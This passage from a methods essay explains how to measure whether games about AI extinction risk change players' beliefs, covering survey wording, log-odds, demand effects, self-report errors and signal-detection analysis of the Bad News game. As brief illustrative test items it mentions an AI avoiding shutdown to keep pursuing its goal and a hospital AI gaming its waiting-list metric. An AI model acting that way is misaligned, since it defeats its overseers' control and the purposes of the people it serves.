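The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. It included experts' probability of human extinction, for example 5%, and a reader of the AI Impacts post pointed out that anyone who started with a higher estimate might sensibly lower it towards the experts'. A drop in someone's estimate can therefore mean that they believed what they read.

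AI Impacts called this a "small and scrappy poll", done to satisfy its own curiosity and without careful analysis or error checking. If it divided the main round evenly, about 45 people read each argument, and around nine would have moved up on a typical one, so its ranking of the arguments is not very reliable. The effects of the slider and the buttons are more credible because they draw on larger groups, though their sizes are still uncertain.

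### Why percentage points mislead near zero

A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% are both one percentage point. In odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, they are very different. Going from 1% to 2% takes the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, which roughly doubles them. Going from 50% to 51% multiplies them by only 1.04. Statisticians often use the natural logarithm of the odds:

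log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

A rise from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while a rise from 50% to 51% adds 0.04. The log-odds scale fits Bayes' rule, under which evidence multiplies the odds. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 adds 0.69 to everyone's log-odds, but it moves a person at 1% to about 2% and a person at 50% to about 67%. A researcher who compared percentage points would conclude that the evidence had hardly affected the person at 1%.

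The choice of scale can reverse a finding. Karger says that on one question in FRI's tournament, the gap between two groups' forecasts shrank from about 5.5 percentage points to 2.5 after they debated, while one group's forecast remained about ten times the other's. The groups closed more than half the gap measured in percentage points but hardly converged when their forecasts are compared as a ratio.

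Log-odds also cause problems when answers are at or near zero. An answer of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so the analyst has to drop it or replace it with something. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the same tournament, excluded zeros from its averages. In a study of a game, excluding zeros would remove the firmest sceptics, including any who went from 0% to 5%. Tiny answers can also dominate the results. Someone who goes from 1 in 30 million to 1 in a million adds 3.4 to their log-odds, as much as someone who goes from 1% to 23%, and FRI's experience suggests that many people don't intend such small numbers to be very precise.

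The median is less affected by extreme answers at the other end of the scale. A minority who say 80% or 90% can pull the mean far above the typical answer, as in the expert survey, where the mean was 16.2% and the median 5%. But the median can stay the same even when players change their answers. If five players start at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%, and two of them go from 1% to 4% and from 30% to 60%, the median is 10% both times while the mean rises from 25% to 32%.

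For most game studies it makes sense to report the mean in percentage points, which readers understand, and to add the median at each time point if the answers are lopsided. Log-odds are necessary when many players start below about 5%, or when the groups being compared start from different levels. Researchers should choose the main measure and decide how to treat zeros before seeing the data, because otherwise they could too easily try all three measures and publish the one that favours the game.

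### Counting only the people who moved up

People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, for no particular reason. If 1,000 people play a game that has no effect, 600 might repeat their first answer on the second questionnaire, while 200 answer ten points higher and 200 ten points lower. The average hasn't changed, but the organisers could report that 20% of players "became more aware of AI risk" by counting the random increases and ignoring the decreases.

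Counting only the participants who raised their estimates can mislead. In the AI Impacts figures, a fifth of participants raised their estimates, but 15% lowered them. The count also rises when the instrument is less precise. Answers move more in both directions with a slider than with a text box, so switching to a slider could increase the number of people who "became more aware" with no change in anyone's beliefs.

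Evaluators can avoid this error by reporting how many players moved up, moved down and stayed the same, along with the average change. They also need the same figures from the comparison group. If 20% of players and 20% of people who read an unrelated article moved up, the organisers have no grounds for crediting the game with the players' upward movement.

### Questions without probabilities

If people handle small probabilities badly, researchers might do better to ask which threats they consider most likely. Elsey and Moss, working for the research group Rethink Priorities, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three most likely causes of human extinction, and estimate that 9% of the population would name AI. When the polling company YouGov offered a list of threats, about 17% picked AI. The open question may get a lower figure because people don't think of AI until someone mentions it,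 or because they worry about looking silly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, has used a similar open question.

An open list is easy to answer and, if it comes before any mention of AI, doesn't hint that AI is the expected reply. After an AI game, however, players may list AI only because they have just been thinking about it. A list also doesn't measure how likely people think a threat is. And with only three spaces, naming one threat leaves less room for others. Elsey and Moss found that voters for Reform, a right-wing British party, tended to name AI more often than others did, and suggest that this may be because they were much less likely to name climate change and so had a space left.

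Agreement questions have a similar weakness when they compare AI with something else. One common question uses a statement by the Center for AI Safety, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. When the researchers asked a new sample for reasons, 36% of those who disagreed said that other priorities mattered more, and only 23% said that AI would not cause extinction. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". A player could therefore come to take AI much more seriously and still disagree with the statement.

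Worry scales let people say how they feel without doing arithmetic, and questions about policy support are closer to campaigners' goals. Neither can replace a risk estimate. Karger suspects that people whose estimates differ tenfold might still agree on measures such as making AI companies liable for harm. Policy questions should be specific, because people may say yes to "do you support regulating AI?" while thinking about privacy, copyright or their jobs.

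Combining several questions into a scale reduces the effect of noise in any single answer. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) used five seven-point questions about AI's effect on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. The scale's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions, was very high, at 0.92 out of 1. But none of the questions mentions loss of control, so a game could change a player's view of AI takeover without changing the score. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) includes a question about whether unchecked AI development could pose existential threats in its set of risk questions. It measures perceived benefits separately, because someone can expect both great benefits and great dangers. But its risk score still combines existential danger with social, economic and political dangers. If a game raised only the existential answer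 by one point, the average of a five-question scale would rise by 0.2.

Other recent instruments are further from the subject. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asked people to rate their concern about twelve kinds of AI risk from 1 to 5 and to judge ten scenarios about subjects such as hiring and surveillance. The "AI Anxiety" scale in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) has 13 questions about competence, jobs, stress, privacy and the possibility that AI becomes conscious. Its developers built it using data simulated by language models and planned to validate it on people afterwards. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) does cover loss of human control. It also usefully includes pairs of opposite statements, such as one that human doctors will still be better than AI in 10–20 years and one that AI will be as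 good or better. A person who agrees with both is probably agreeing out of habit. None of these instruments is a validated scale of AI existential risk, so evaluators will probably have to combine single questions until researchers publish one.

### A specimen question set

The questions below could go to players and a comparison group, in the same order and format each time. The open list comes first because the later questions mention AI. Question 3 checks whether a game has made players gloomier about everything, and question 4 shows whether their views of government explain a change in their answers to question 2. Question 5 is included because an answer of 50% can mean "I have no idea". It covers only how sure people are of their answer, because the Harvard survey's confidence scale ran up to "firm, unchangeable view", which mixes sureness with refusing to reconsider.

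1. "Which three things do you think are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years?" Three empty boxes.
2. "What is the chance that, before 2100, AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of humanity's future away from people? Include cases where someone uses AI to kill everyone. Do not include job losses, or a government that uses AI to stay in power." A text box for a percentage, with decimals allowed and a "don't know" option. Beside it: "50% means 500 chances in 1,000, 5% means 50 in 1,000, and 0.1% means 1 in 1,000."
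3. "What is the chance that, before 2100, nuclear war causes human extinction?" The same text box.
4. "Now assume that governments place no new limits on companies developing AI. What would your answer to question 2 be?" The same text box.
5. "How sure are you of your answer to question 2?" From 1 (a pure guess) to 5 (very sure).
6. "How much does the possibility in question 2 worry you?" From 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely).
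7. "AI will bring large benefits to people in my country." From 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).
8. "Companies should need a government licence to train the most powerful AI systems, even if this delays useful products." The same seven-point scale.
9. "What is the main reason for your answer to question 2?" An empty box, which researchers read without knowing who played the game.

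## Why players' own accounts of changing their minds mislead

An organiser with little time might skip most of those questions and just ask players whether the game changed their minds. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson had 100 people in the United States read one of four short texts about AI risk, then asked them directly how the reading had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who said "much more concerned", and about 80% said they were more supportive of regulation. Wilson concluded that brief educational material can moderately shift public concern.

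His design can't support that conclusion, because he took no measurement before the reading and had no group that read nothing. But he assigned the texts at random, so he could compare them. One text reported experts' worries, and another explained how an AI might pursue its goals too literally. A third compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and the last told a story about gradually losing control. The story had the highest average and the text on literal goals the lowest, but the four did not differ significantly (F = 1.67, p = .179). If all four had worked equally well, chance would have produced differences at least this large about 18% of the time.

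Wilson supports his claim of a moderate shift with an effect size called Cohen's f, which was 0.228 for concern. Cohen's f measures how far the four groups' averages lie from one another, compared with the spread of answers within each group. If every text had caused an equally large increase in its readers' worry, f would be no higher than if none of the texts had any effect. With 100 people in four groups, f² = F × 3 ÷ 96. Chance alone produces an F of about 1, and so an f of about 0.18, which is close to Wilson's figure of 0.176 for regulation.

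When AI Impacts took risk estimates before and after people read an argument, only 20% gave a higher estimate the second time, but its poll differed from Wilson's study in more than the question. Wilson asked about concern rather than a risk estimate, he used different texts, and 20 of his 100 readers were friends and family. People in the AI Impacts poll had given a number minutes earlier and could easily repeat it. To find out how much the question matters, researchers have to give everyone the same material and vary only the question.

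### Answering a question nobody asked

In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) ran experiments on a type of question that pollsters often use, such as whether a scandal makes people more or less likely to vote for a politician. In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 Alabama voters this question about Roy Moore, a Republican Senate candidate accused of sexual misconduct, and 29% said the allegations made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think most of these voters meant that they supported him anyway. They use the term "response substitution" for when people answer a question about change by expressing what they think now.

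In one of Graham and Coppock's tests, people read a profile of Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator, that included an accusation of sexual harassment. Asked how the accusation had affected them, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock also ran a randomised experiment in which some people read the profile without the accusation, and everyone rated their support on a seven-point scale. Contrary to the self-reports, the accusation lowered Republicans' support by about 2 points and left Democrats' support unchanged.

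Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the change questions gave the wrong direction in 12 of 20 comparisons, while tossing a coin would have done so in about 10. Some true effects were close to zero, where getting the direction wrong matters less, but the change questions often suggested large effects in those cases too. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)* includes results for a list of provisions in the 2017 tax law. The experiment detected no significant effect in either party, yet 70% of Republicans said the list made them more supportive of the law and 58% of Democrats said it made them less so. Among people who were first asked how much they supported the law, these figures were 30% and 33%. The groups were small, with 37 to 52 people each, but a difference that large is hard to explain if people were reporting a change they had noticed.

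The same thing could easily happen after a game about AI takeover, especially if the players were worried before they arrived. Suppose 70 of 100 players are already worried about AI, and the game makes 10 of them more worried and affects nobody else. Afterwards, the organisers ask, "Did the game make you more concerned about AI?" If those 10 say yes, and 40 of the other 60 worried players also say yes because they are concerned and want to say so, the organisers will report that the game moved 50% of the players, when it moved 10%.

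### Missing the change, or its cause

Players who understand the question may still not know what changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for a cause, they pick one that seems plausible. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. The scene's emotional impact was almost the same with or without the passage, yet 86% of the students who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, which suggests that the readers were also relying on a general idea of what makes a scene moving. Similarly, a player might say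 that the AI's betrayal of its makers changed their mind, because a betrayal seems like something that would.

This evidence has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their data can't rule out this explanation. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people can be quite accurate about how they choose. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine features, then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers compared these reports with the importance that each person's choices implied. The average correlation was at least 0.80 in two studies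 of homes and 0.57 in a study of films, with 1 being a perfect match. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers who had seen the same choices.

So what players say about their own thinking deserves some weight. But Morris and colleagues asked people to choose between options with listed features, and those people could observe themselves making 100 such choices. A player may revise her opinion of AI only once during an evening, perhaps influenced by a remark she has since forgotten.

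To report a change accurately, a player also has to remember what she used to think. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing, the practice of sending pupils to schools in other neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing in groups of three. Each group also included a student who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently for the other side. As Nisbett and Wilson recount, most supporters of busing became opponents. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing all along, whereas students who had not taken part in the discussions recalled their opinions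 accurately. Nobody reported that the discussion had changed their position.

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) found a similar error after students read a text, and its results give a rough estimate of the error's size. The researchers asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child and selected 128 with strong views. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, each student read a text that either supported or opposed their view, answered again on the same nine-point scale and tried to recall their first answer. The researchers recoded the scale so that 1 was the strongest form of a student's original view. Students who read an opposing text moved from 2.23 to 4.02 on average, a shift of 1.79 points, but they recalled starting at 3.58, which implies a shift of only 0.44.

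Some of that movement may have had nothing to do with the text, because people picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. After reading, students given the opposing text were 1.54 points milder in their current views than students given the supporting text, and 1.10 points milder in their memories of their earlier views. The text therefore shifted their memories about 70% as much as it shifted their views. Students who remembered the text better were no better at remembering their earlier views, so paying close attention to a game may not help players notice that it has changed their minds.

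Poor memory leads people to report too little change, while response substitution can lead them to report too much. Evaluators can't assume these errors cancel out, because their sizes depend on who the players are and how the question is worded.

### When a 6 no longer means a 6

Comparing answers from before and after a game solves the memory problem, but it works only if players use the scale the same way both times. Suppose Dana, the hypothetical player from earlier sections, rates her understanding of AI risk at 6 out of 10 because she reads the news. During the game, she discovers several problems she had never considered. Afterwards she gives herself a 6 again, although she has learned a lot, and says she would now rate her earlier understanding at 3. Psychologists call this response-shift bias, a change in what the points on a scale mean to the person using it.

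*Internal Invalidity in Pretest-Posttest Self-Report Evaluations* (Howard et al., 1979) gives the example of a US Air Force communication course that aimed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course than before it. In interviews, they explained that they hadn't realised how dogmatic they were at the start. Howard and colleagues recommended asking people after a course to rate both their current and earlier selves, so that both ratings use the same standard.

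This remedy relies on the kind of memory that Wolfe and Williams found unreliable. If Dana calls her earlier understanding a 3, she may be judging it by a better standard, or she may be exaggerating how much she learned because people are supposed to learn at a workshop. Evaluators can't tell which from her two answers. Vague self-ratings carry the most risk. Asking for the percentage chance of a clearly defined event is safer, especially if the second questionnaire repeats the definition. To measure understanding, evaluators can avoid the problem by scoring players' answers to factual questions.

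### Telling the organisers what they want to hear

A demand effect is a change in answers that arises because participants guess what the researcher hopes to find. Players who remember their earlier views and understand the question may still say their views have changed when they know they haven't. A game about AI risk gives them plenty of clues, which may include a safety organisation's name on the opening screen, a story in which humanity dies out unless they cooperate, and a final page that asks them to sign a petition. A randomised comparison group doesn't remove the problem, because only the players have seen those clues.

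Researchers have tried to measure demand effects by creating them on purpose. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 participants. They told randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying participants to answer as expected didn't consistently change them. Online participants seem less eager or less able to help researchers than many critics suppose.

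In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth used 11 standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger. They told some participants that the researchers expected a high response and others that they expected a low one. On average, the gap between these groups was only 0.13 SD. When they instead told participants that a high or low response would be a favour to the researchers, the gap grew to about 0.6 SD. An ordinary hint therefore can't explain a large effect, but it could account for much of a small one, such as a 0.15 SD rise in worry after a game.

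Both teams studied people who answered online and would never meet the researchers. A player at a tabletop exercise may have spent four hours with a friendly facilitator who obviously cares about AI risk, and may fill in the questionnaire with that facilitator still in the room. The pressure this creates could be closer to the request for a favour than to the hint. Nobody has shown how large the effect is for AI exercises, and some players may react to pressure by insisting that nothing has changed. But evaluators shouldn't assume that the reassuring results from online surveys apply. Personal ties might increase the pressure. Wilson thanks his friends and family for listening to him talk about AI risk for months, whether they were interested or "too polite to tell me to stop". He could have reported their answers separately from those of the 80 strangers he recruited through Prolific, a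 website for paid survey participants.

### Enjoyable, convincing and persuasive

Feedback forms often ask whether a game was fun or persuasive, but players can rate it highly on both without changing their minds. A player can enjoy an evening of bluffing and bargaining without believing in the scenario. She can also think the game makes its case well, or would persuade other people, while her own view stays the same. The music argument in the AI Impacts poll, for example, got comparatively good ratings but did little to raise estimates.

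Campaign designers have for years used people's ratings of how persuasive messages seem to choose between drafts. Daniel O'Keefe's *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018) collected studies covering 151 pairs of messages and compared these ratings with the messages' actual effects. The message rated more persuasive was actually more persuasive in about 58% of the pairs. If the same rate applied to games, a designer who used ratings to choose between two versions 50 times would choose correctly about 29 times, compared with 25 by tossing a coin.

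The two messages in many of the pairs may have been similar, and ratings could be more useful for identifying a version that is plainly confusing or dull. Enjoyment also matters, since people won't learn much from a game they abandon after five minutes. But a team that wants to know which ending persuades players has to assign the endings at random and measure their beliefs.

### Remedies and their costs

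Asking for the same risk estimate before and after play is usually the best place to start, because players don't have to remember their earlier views or work out what changed them. It takes a few extra minutes at the beginning, and organisers have to match each player's two answers, perhaps with a code number. Answering the questions before play can also change the later answers, which is called a testing effect. Someone who has just estimated the chance of human extinction may pay more attention to that part of the game, or may repeat the first number to look consistent. Giving the first questionnaire to a random half of the players would show whether it affects answers to the second. Organisers could show players their earlier answers to prevent memory errors, as Hessler, Simon and colleagues did with one group of readers in *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, but seeing the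 old number might also discourage people from changing it.

Some browser games would lose visitors if they opened with a questionnaire. Graham and Coppock's counterfactual format is a simple substitute. The player gives a current estimate and is then asked: "Imagine that you had not played this game. What would your estimate have been?" The difference between the two answers is the player's own guess at the game's effect. In Graham and Coppock's tests, this format got the direction of the effect wrong in 3 of 20 comparisons, though in two of those three, neither the format nor the experiment found an effect distinguishable from zero.

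The guesses can still be inaccurate. In the Cornish test, the format suggested that Democrats' support had fallen by about half a point, when it hadn't changed. It also suggested that Republicans' support had fallen by 1.07 points, when the actual drop was about 2. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the result as a measure of what people believe about the effect. Their tests used short pieces of information, and imagining that you had never read one sentence is probably easier than imagining that you had never taken part in a four-hour exercise.

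SurveyMonkey tried both formats with a question about COVID after a new variant emerged. With the change question, 39% of people said they had become more concerned and 16% less concerned, compared with 17% and 8% in the counterfactual format. A campaign could therefore more than double the increase in concern it reports just by choosing the change question, though the lower figures aren't necessarily more accurate.

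Neither format prevents players from guessing what the organisers want. Researchers can make that harder by separating the survey from the game. A polling company could recruit people for a study of leisure and current affairs, have them play, and question them two days later in a survey that mixes AI with other subjects and doesn't mention the game's makers. This costs more and loses players who ignore the second invitation. People also agree to take part without being told the study's full purpose, so the researchers need ethical approval and should explain the study afterwards.

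Researchers can also vary the demand deliberately, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did. Suppose 100 players and 100 people in a comparison group rate their worry from 0 to 10. The researchers tell a random half of each group that they expect high ratings, and the other half that they expect low ones.

| Group | Average worry when told to expect high ratings | Average worry when told to expect low ratings |
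|---|---|---|
| Players | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Comparison group | 5.0 | 4.8 |

The lowest plausible effect comes from comparing players who heard the low message with non-players who heard the high one, which gives 5.6 − 5.0 = 0.6 points. The highest comes from comparing players who heard the high message with non-players who heard the low one, which gives 6.0 − 4.8 = 1.2 points. If the game's own clues shift answers no more than these messages do, the true effect should lie between 0.6 and 1.2 points, apart from sampling error. That condition may fail, because a facilitator might well influence answers more than a sentence on a form does. The design also needs more people, because each comparison uses only half of each group. With an SD of 2, the standard error is 0.4 points for 50 people against 50, and 0.28 for 100 against 100.

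Asking again after a few weeks gives players time to forget the facilitator and the excitement of the ending. If their estimates are still higher than those of a comparison group, politeness is a less likely explanation. If the difference has disappeared, the evaluator can't tell whether the players were being polite at first or had changed their minds and then changed back. Some players won't reply, and those who do may be the ones who liked the game most.

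### What interviews can find

Interviews and open questions are still useful, because they can reveal things the evaluator didn't think to ask about. A player of the Civilization V mod might explain that the visible danger counter reassured her, while a questionnaire might show only that she wasn't worried. Players can also say which rules confused them, what they were trying to do and which scenes they remember.

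Players are less reliable when they say which moment changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson expect such reports to be accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, but an interviewer can't tell whether it was. If eight out of ten players name the scene in which a shutdown fails, the designers have a good reason to test that scene. They can make a second version without it, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the messy crib, and randomly assign players to one version or the other. If beliefs change just as much without the scene, then players remembered it but it made no measurable difference to what they believed.

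## Testing whether players judge better or are only more worried

Even if that trial finds that the failed shutdown raises players' risk estimates, the designers won't know whether they have improved anyone's judgement, because experts disagree so widely that a higher estimate isn't necessarily a better one. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%.

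The 111 experts in Field's survey fell into two broad camps. One sees future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The camps disagree less about what to do. Although 43% of the experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

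Field also found that many experts didn't know the arguments well. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to stay switched on, fairly well or better. Experts who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, were less likely to agree that we can always just turn AI off (15%, compared with 41% of the rest). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, which would be encouraging for makers of educational games. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the worry may have come first. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme.

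The survey randomly assigned participants one of four short readings, which might have shown whether the readings changed opinions, but it found no significant change. 87 people got past that stage, so about 22 read each passage, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

An evaluator therefore needs an outcome that both camps would accept as an improvement. One candidate is players' ability to tell well-supported claims about AI from baseless ones.

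### Separating judgement from readiness to believe

Signal detection theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will never miss one, but will also report flocks of birds as aircraft. The theory separates discrimination (the ability to tell one kind of thing from another) from the response criterion (here, a person's general readiness to call claims credible).

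Before playing a game, a hypothetical person calls 70% of well-supported claims about AI credible, and 30% of baseless ones. Afterwards she accepts 85% of the well-supported claims and 50% of the baseless ones. An evaluator who had asked only about well-supported claims would report that she had learned a lot. The standard formulas use both figures:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

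H is the share of well-supported claims that she calls credible, and F is the share of baseless claims that she calls credible. The function z takes a share and gives the point on the normal, bell-shaped curve with that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies below the centre, so z(0.50) = 0. The function also gives z(0.70) = 0.524, z(0.30) = −0.524 and z(0.85) = 1.036.

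Before: d′ = 0.524 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.05, and c = −½ × (0.524 − 0.524) = 0.

Afterwards: d′ = 1.036 − 0 ≈ 1.04, and c = −½ × (1.036 + 0) ≈ −0.52.

Her discrimination (d′) has stayed near 1.04 while her criterion (c) has fallen by half a standard deviation, so she now accepts more claims of both kinds, well-supported and baseless. If the game had taught her to judge claims better, she might have accepted 80% of the well-supported ones and 20% of the baseless ones, which would have raised d′ to 1.68 and left c at 0.

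These formulas assume that how plausible she finds claims of each kind follows a bell curve, and that the two curves overlap and have equal width. Discrimination is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the criterion is the level of plausibility at which she starts saying "credible". If c falls, she may have lowered her standard, or the game may have made every claim about AI seem more plausible. We can't tell which from her answers, but in both cases she has become no better at sorting claims.

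The evaluator also has to decide which claims count as well supported. "AI will probably kill everyone this century" can't go on the list, because experts disagree about whether it is well supported. Both of Field's camps should agree on how to classify each claim, and the list should include good and bad news about AI.

| | Well supported | Baseless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Most AI experts in a 2025 survey said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. | Physicists have proved that any AI smarter than people will destroy them. |
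| Reassuring | In a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. | Engineers have proved that people will always be able to switch off an AI. |

A player who has only become more worried might accept more alarming claims and fewer reassuring ones, whether the claims are true or false. If the evaluator pooled all four types of claim, the two shifts could cancel out and leave c at zero. Calculating d′ and c separately for alarming and reassuring claims is safer.

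With short lists, some people will accept every claim or none, which makes z infinite. A common correction adds half a "credible" answer and one extra claim to each list, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

### What happened with Bad News

Psychologists have already argued over this problem in research on games about fake news. In Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player produces fake news and tries to win followers without losing all credibility. The game rewards six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. Its designers compared it to a vaccine, hoping that people who had practised these techniques would recognise them elsewhere.

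In *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019), about 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items from 1 to 7 before and after the game. The researchers invented three false items and took two true ones from real news. Ratings of the false items fell by at least 0.30 SD and ratings of the true ones by no more than 0.04 SD, so the researchers concluded that players had become better at spotting misinformation. In a 2019 article on the media blog Inforrm, they acknowledged that the players had chosen to take part. *Good News about Bad News* (2020), a randomised trial, compared the game with Tetris and found an effect of 0.60 SD on ratings of false posts. It did not report the ratings that participants gave to true posts.

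Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed data from five papers on Bad News and Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19. Participants had rated items on seven-point scales, so the reanalysis could treat each point in turn as the dividing line between "true" and "fake". Plotting H against F at every dividing line produces a curve, and the area under it measures discrimination. This area is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who rates every true item above every false one.

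In the 2019 data, this area rose only from 0.88 to 0.91 (0.17 SD), while players' general scepticism rose by 0.40 SD. In the Tetris trial, the area for Bad News players rose from 0.73 to 0.75, which could easily be chance, while their scepticism rose by 0.47 SD. According to the reanalysis, when the true and false items were comparable, the games made people more suspicious of all news but no better at telling true from false.

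A game that makes players doubt true and false news alike could do harm, because most people see far more true news than false. Suppose a reader sees 90 true stories and 10 false ones, and believes 80% of the true stories and 40% of the false. She wrongly doubts 18 true stories and believes 4 false ones, which makes 22 mistakes. If a game lowers both rates by ten points, she doubts 27 true stories and believes 3 false ones, which makes 30.

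In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of students in Canada repeated the Tetris trial with 353 participants and more true posts. Among Bad News players, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 SD and belief in true posts by 0.51 SD. The area under the curve didn't change, although the teams hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

The game's designers responded partly by changing the training. They worked with Leder, Schellinger and colleagues on *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (2024), which added exercises that told players whether they had judged items correctly. In an experiment with 2,558 people, those who played and did the exercises improved their discrimination by 0.06 SD, a statistically significant but tiny amount. Those who only played did not improve.

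Van der Linden then co-wrote a broader defence, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this fairly persuasive but points out that all the data came from one extended research group. If the group's experiments share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to recognise, pooling them won't remove it.

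The critics have also tested the most favourable result for Bad News, a 0.45 SD gain in discrimination among 1,002 people in India. The original study used one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave 150 Indian participants the same headlines but swapped the two sets for about half of them. Discrimination changed by only 0.04 SD. It didn't improve even among participants who saw the headlines in the original order, so the order can't fully explain the earlier result. However, the headlines had aged, and the sample was too small to detect a very small gain.

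The evidence that Bad News players become better judges is weak. The larger analysis favours the designers for the wider family of games and videos, but independent teams need to repeat it. Neither side now disputes that researchers should measure discrimination and general scepticism separately.

An AI-risk game would probably have the opposite effect, leading players to believe more alarming claims, but an evaluator could make the same mistakes. Seabrooke and colleagues argue that the two true headlines in the 2019 study were so well known that players already rated them close to the maximum, and that this distorted the comparison. An evaluator should therefore use many more than five claims about AI, and the well-supported and baseless ones should be equally familiar.

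### Knowledge questions and new cases

Players can also answer questions whose correct answers don't depend on how risky AI really is. One example is why, according to people who worry about AI, a system that doesn't fear death might still avoid a shutdown. The answer is that it couldn't achieve its goal while switched off. A fair test would also cover the arguments of people who are less worried, such as why some researchers expect future AI to have no goals of its own.

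Field's experts rated their own familiarity with technical terms, but someone can recognise "instrumental convergence" without being able to explain it, or understand the idea without having heard the phrase. Open questions avoid this problem. In a demanding version, players write the best case for the view they reject. People who hold that view then read these answers mixed with genuine ones and guess which are genuine, and a player whose answer passes has understood the view without believing it.

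Remembering the game isn't enough, however. Players also need to transfer what they learned, which means applying it to a case they haven't seen before. After a game about a race between AI laboratories, a researcher might describe an AI system that was trained to shorten a hospital's waiting list and starts rejecting referrals from family doctors, then ask players what went wrong and whether more computing power would fix it. The system pursued the measure its developers gave it instead of what they wanted, and greater capability might only help it find more ways to do so.

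The test also needs cases where the game's lesson doesn't apply. For example, a thief might use an AI system to write convincing emails, with the system doing exactly what he asks, or a bridge design might fail because somebody typed the wrong load. Suppose a player blames misaligned goals in 9 of 10 cases where they are the cause, and in 8 of 10 where they aren't. Her score on the first ten is excellent, but she tells the two kinds of case apart poorly (d′ = 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44) because she has mainly learned to give the same explanation for everything.

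Transfer has been hard to show for Bad News. *Good News about Bad News* tested people on headlines that differed from those in the game, but the researchers had invented the false ones. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) therefore tested whether the effect carries over to real misinformation. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, signal detection analysis finds no gain in discrimination in that paper's experiment with 1,216 people, and a gain of 0.13 SD in only one of the two groups in a second experiment.

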